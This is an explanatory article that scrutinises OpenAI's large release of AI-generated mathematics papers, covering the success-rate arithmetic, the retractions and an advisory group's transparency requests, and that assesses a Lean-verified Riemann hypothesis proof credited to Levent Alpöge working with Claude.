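Some of the most striking results were exceptions to the usual procedure. One is a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI says that people edited the zeta paper for readability. Another result proves an important case of the Hodge conjecture, which, like the Riemann hypothesis, is a Millennium Prize problem. Because these results were exceptions, OpenAI's average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result is a poor guide to what the results that attracted the most attention required.

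### Why 372 out of 4,000 is not a success rate

The 372 are families of related papers and the 4,000 are problems, so dividing one by the other, which gives 9.3 percent, doesn't give the share of problems solved. One problem might have led to several families, or several problems to one, and families that contain only partial progress aren't solutions.

OpenAI's selection can make the figure too low, because the calculation counts a correct solution to a minor problem as a failure if OpenAI left it out. Errors in the published papers make the figure too high. Infobae reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean version. If each family has one main result, about 156 families have a Lean version, equal to 3.9 percent of the number of problems posed.

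Even an accurate count would mean little unless readers knew what the 4,000 problems were. A 9 percent success rate would be extraordinary on conjectures that experts had tried and failed to prove, but less impressive if the model had written many of the questions, because it could have chosen ones that suited its methods. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had written many of them, because some were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this, according to Infobae.

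The three-hour average has a similar flaw, because it covers only the results. If each of the 4,000 problems took three hours, the evaluation used 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, or about 32 hours per family. The real figure could be higher or lower, depending on how long OpenAI let the failures run, and would be higher if OpenAI tried some problems more than once.

### Corrections

Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI says an internal audit found the error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists the changes, which include repaired proofs, corrected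 claims and clearer assumptions. The withdrawals left 719 manuscripts in the repository, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

Experts could have read very few of the 722 papers within a day, so the fact that only three were withdrawn is weak evidence that the rest are correct. Sutherland expects most of the papers to turn out to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors that may be serious. He is most concerned about the results without a Lean version. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found only seven relevant and just one formally verified.

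Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said OpenAI should have announced the papers that had Lean proofs before the others. That would have taken little effort, since the company already knew which papers had them. In August, all ten of its Astra results had come with complete Lean proofs, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems*. OpenAI also named the model then, but did not say how many problems it had tried.

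### The October release and the Advisory Group's list

OpenAI says it drew on AGMAI's advice, but International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed the findings. The table compares the release with the group's main requests.

| What AGMAI asks for | What OpenAI published | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the model | "Internal frontier model" | No |
| Prompts | None | No |
| Summarized chain of thought for each result | Summaries for 10 of the 372 families | Partly |
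| Time and estimated cost of each result | One average, in hours of ChatGPT Pro | Partly |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | About 42% of main results, with more promised | Partly |
| Number of comparable problems that failed | Roughly 4,000 problems posed; no breakdown by difficulty | Partly |
| How the lab chose the problems | An expanded evaluation; no account of who wrote the questions | Partly |
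| A scholarly repository that no lab controls | A GitHub repository run by OpenAI, with a record of changes | Partly |
| Related work cited and proofs written readably | Uneven, with improvements promised | Partly |
| Funding for human understanding | Workshops and conferences promised | Partly |

AGMAI published its recommendations only a week before the release, which is a reasonable excuse for poor writing. The quality of the writing varied a great deal. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the papers AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the ones he looked at cited other mathematicians better than before.

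A week was plenty of time to publish the prompts, though. OpenAI says most of the results followed one fixed procedure, so a single template and the list of problem statements might have covered nearly all of them. Once the model was public, readers could also have used those two documents to check the claim that each agent got only one prompt.

OpenAI openly declined AGMAI's first request, to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. It argues that it has to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics to develop tools for mathematicians. That is a reason to run the tests, but it doesn't justify keeping the unsolved problems private. Sutherland has asked the company to publish the thousands of problems its model didn't solve, and Infobae reports him saying that this is how open science works.

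The release supports the conclusion that an unnamed OpenAI model produced a large body of new mathematics, including well over a hundred main results with Lean proofs. It doesn't establish how often the model succeeds on any defined class of problems. The most useful addition would be a full list of the problems attempted, with the source and outcome of each. The largest release of AI mathematics so far would then have an attempt record like Google DeepMind's for Aletheia, and readers could calculate a success rate for questions that mathematicians had already asked.

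### The Riemann hypothesis

The primary account of the Riemann proof is Alpöge's four-page note, "remark.pdf". He posted it on his personal website on November 20, along with 14 archives of Lean code, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes much of the note.

The result claim is as secure as formal checking can make it. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran several checkers and worked from an inert export of the proof so that nothing in the original files could interfere, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Head Topics reports that Sutherland confirmed the code proves five specified statements, including the Riemann hypothesis and statements related to the generalized Riemann hypothesis,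 which covers a wider family of functions.

The hypothesis limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. Let Λ(n) be the logarithm of p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The *von Mangoldt sum* ψ(X) adds up Λ(n) for all whole numbers n up to X, and it is always fairly close to X. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when there is a constant C such that, for every X of at least 2:

|ψ(X) − X| ≤ C √X (log X)²

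Alpöge's proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof for a simpler setting, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method counts a set of N points by building a polynomial that is zero at each of them with *multiplicity* M, meaning that its first M − 1 derivatives are zero there too. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity, so N × M can't exceed D, and N is at most D/M. A high multiplicity therefore gives a tight limit on N.

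The method doesn't transfer directly because whole numbers cannot be differentiated. The new proof replaces multiplicity with a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that each turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in the chain takes the place of one more order of multiplicity.

### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge writes that he had the two of them combine two different ideas in a simplified "toy" setting, then guided the work to the corresponding situation for the Riemann hypothesis. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. He says tens of contributions left him in awe and describes one, Claude's suggestion that, for a von Mangoldt sum of length X, the chain of theta lifts should have length √X.

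News reports disagree about who deserves credit for this step. Freedom Bunker credits Claude with supplying the chain, while Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge found the chain and Claude worked out its length. The note does not fully support either version. It says that ideas from the toy setting "led us to examine chaining theta lifts", which could fit either account, and it credits Claude by name only with the length.

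In a footnote, Alpöge says that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He says Claude also compiled the note's timeline. Some of the evidence about Claude's contribution therefore comes from Claude, and a transcript of the sessions would be much better evidence than a summary.

The timeline runs from October 6 to November 16, when Alpöge and Claude reached the generalized hypothesis. Its first entry is the "Stepanov determinant", which Mowshowitz identifies as a result OpenAI announced that day. The same release included OpenAI's theorem about zeros beyond 7/8, which Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* calls an important stepping stone. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, still described the full proof as a "very big leap forward".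 If Alpöge and Claude did start from OpenAI's work, their six weeks show what they could do by building on another company's AI-generated mathematics, and OpenAI's model deserves some of the credit.

Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, said he didn't think any human was about to find such a proof, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. That judgment may need revising. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a draft proof of about 900 pages, written without AI, with other mathematicians months earlier. Mathematicians are still checking the draft, and Masullo himself says it has problems, according to Mowshowitz.

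### What is missing

Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge hasn't revealed his prompts or computing budget. He also hasn't specified the version of Claude, the scaffold or the number of failed approaches. Anthropic declined to comment. Readers therefore can't tell whether the proof cost thousands of dollars or millions, or whether a customer could use the same model.

In August, three months earlier, Anthropic had shared more about a smaller result. It announced that an unreleased version of Claude, asked to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, had failed but had improved a related bound. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 percent of the zeta function's zeros satisfy the hypothesis, and Claude raised this to 67.2 percent. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* gives figures for the work, including 31 million output tokens,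 about 60 helper agents and 650 failed ideas. Anthropic could presumably produce similar figures for the November result.

AGMAI's full list of requests applies here, because Alpöge says he published the argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. He also withheld a written draft of more than 250,000 pages, which he called "slop", and plans to write the proof up properly. He could still release the draft with a warning. Few people would read it all, but they could search it for the main ideas and for earlier work that the proof should cite, both of which are hard to find in 17 million lines of Lean.

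Unlike OpenAI's releases, this announcement did not come from a company. Alpöge wrote that he had consulted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, before publishing, and that there was "a constraint to respect". He posted the note the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, and rejected what he called the cynical view of the timing. Anthropic has not made a testable claim about Claude's capabilities, though investors and forecasters could easily read the proof as a demonstration of them.

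The evidence supports the conclusion that the Riemann hypothesis is true and that Alpöge and some version of Claude proved it together, at an unknown cost. It doesn't show that Claude could have done so alone, or with a mathematician who, unlike Alpöge, had not been preparing for the problem since his student days. The missing fact that matters most is who had the two ideas in the toy setting, one of which Alpöge calls "new and shocking". If Claude had them, it supplied original ideas from the beginning and not only near the finish. If Alpöge had them, the proof is mainly evidence of what an exceptional number theorist can do with Claude.
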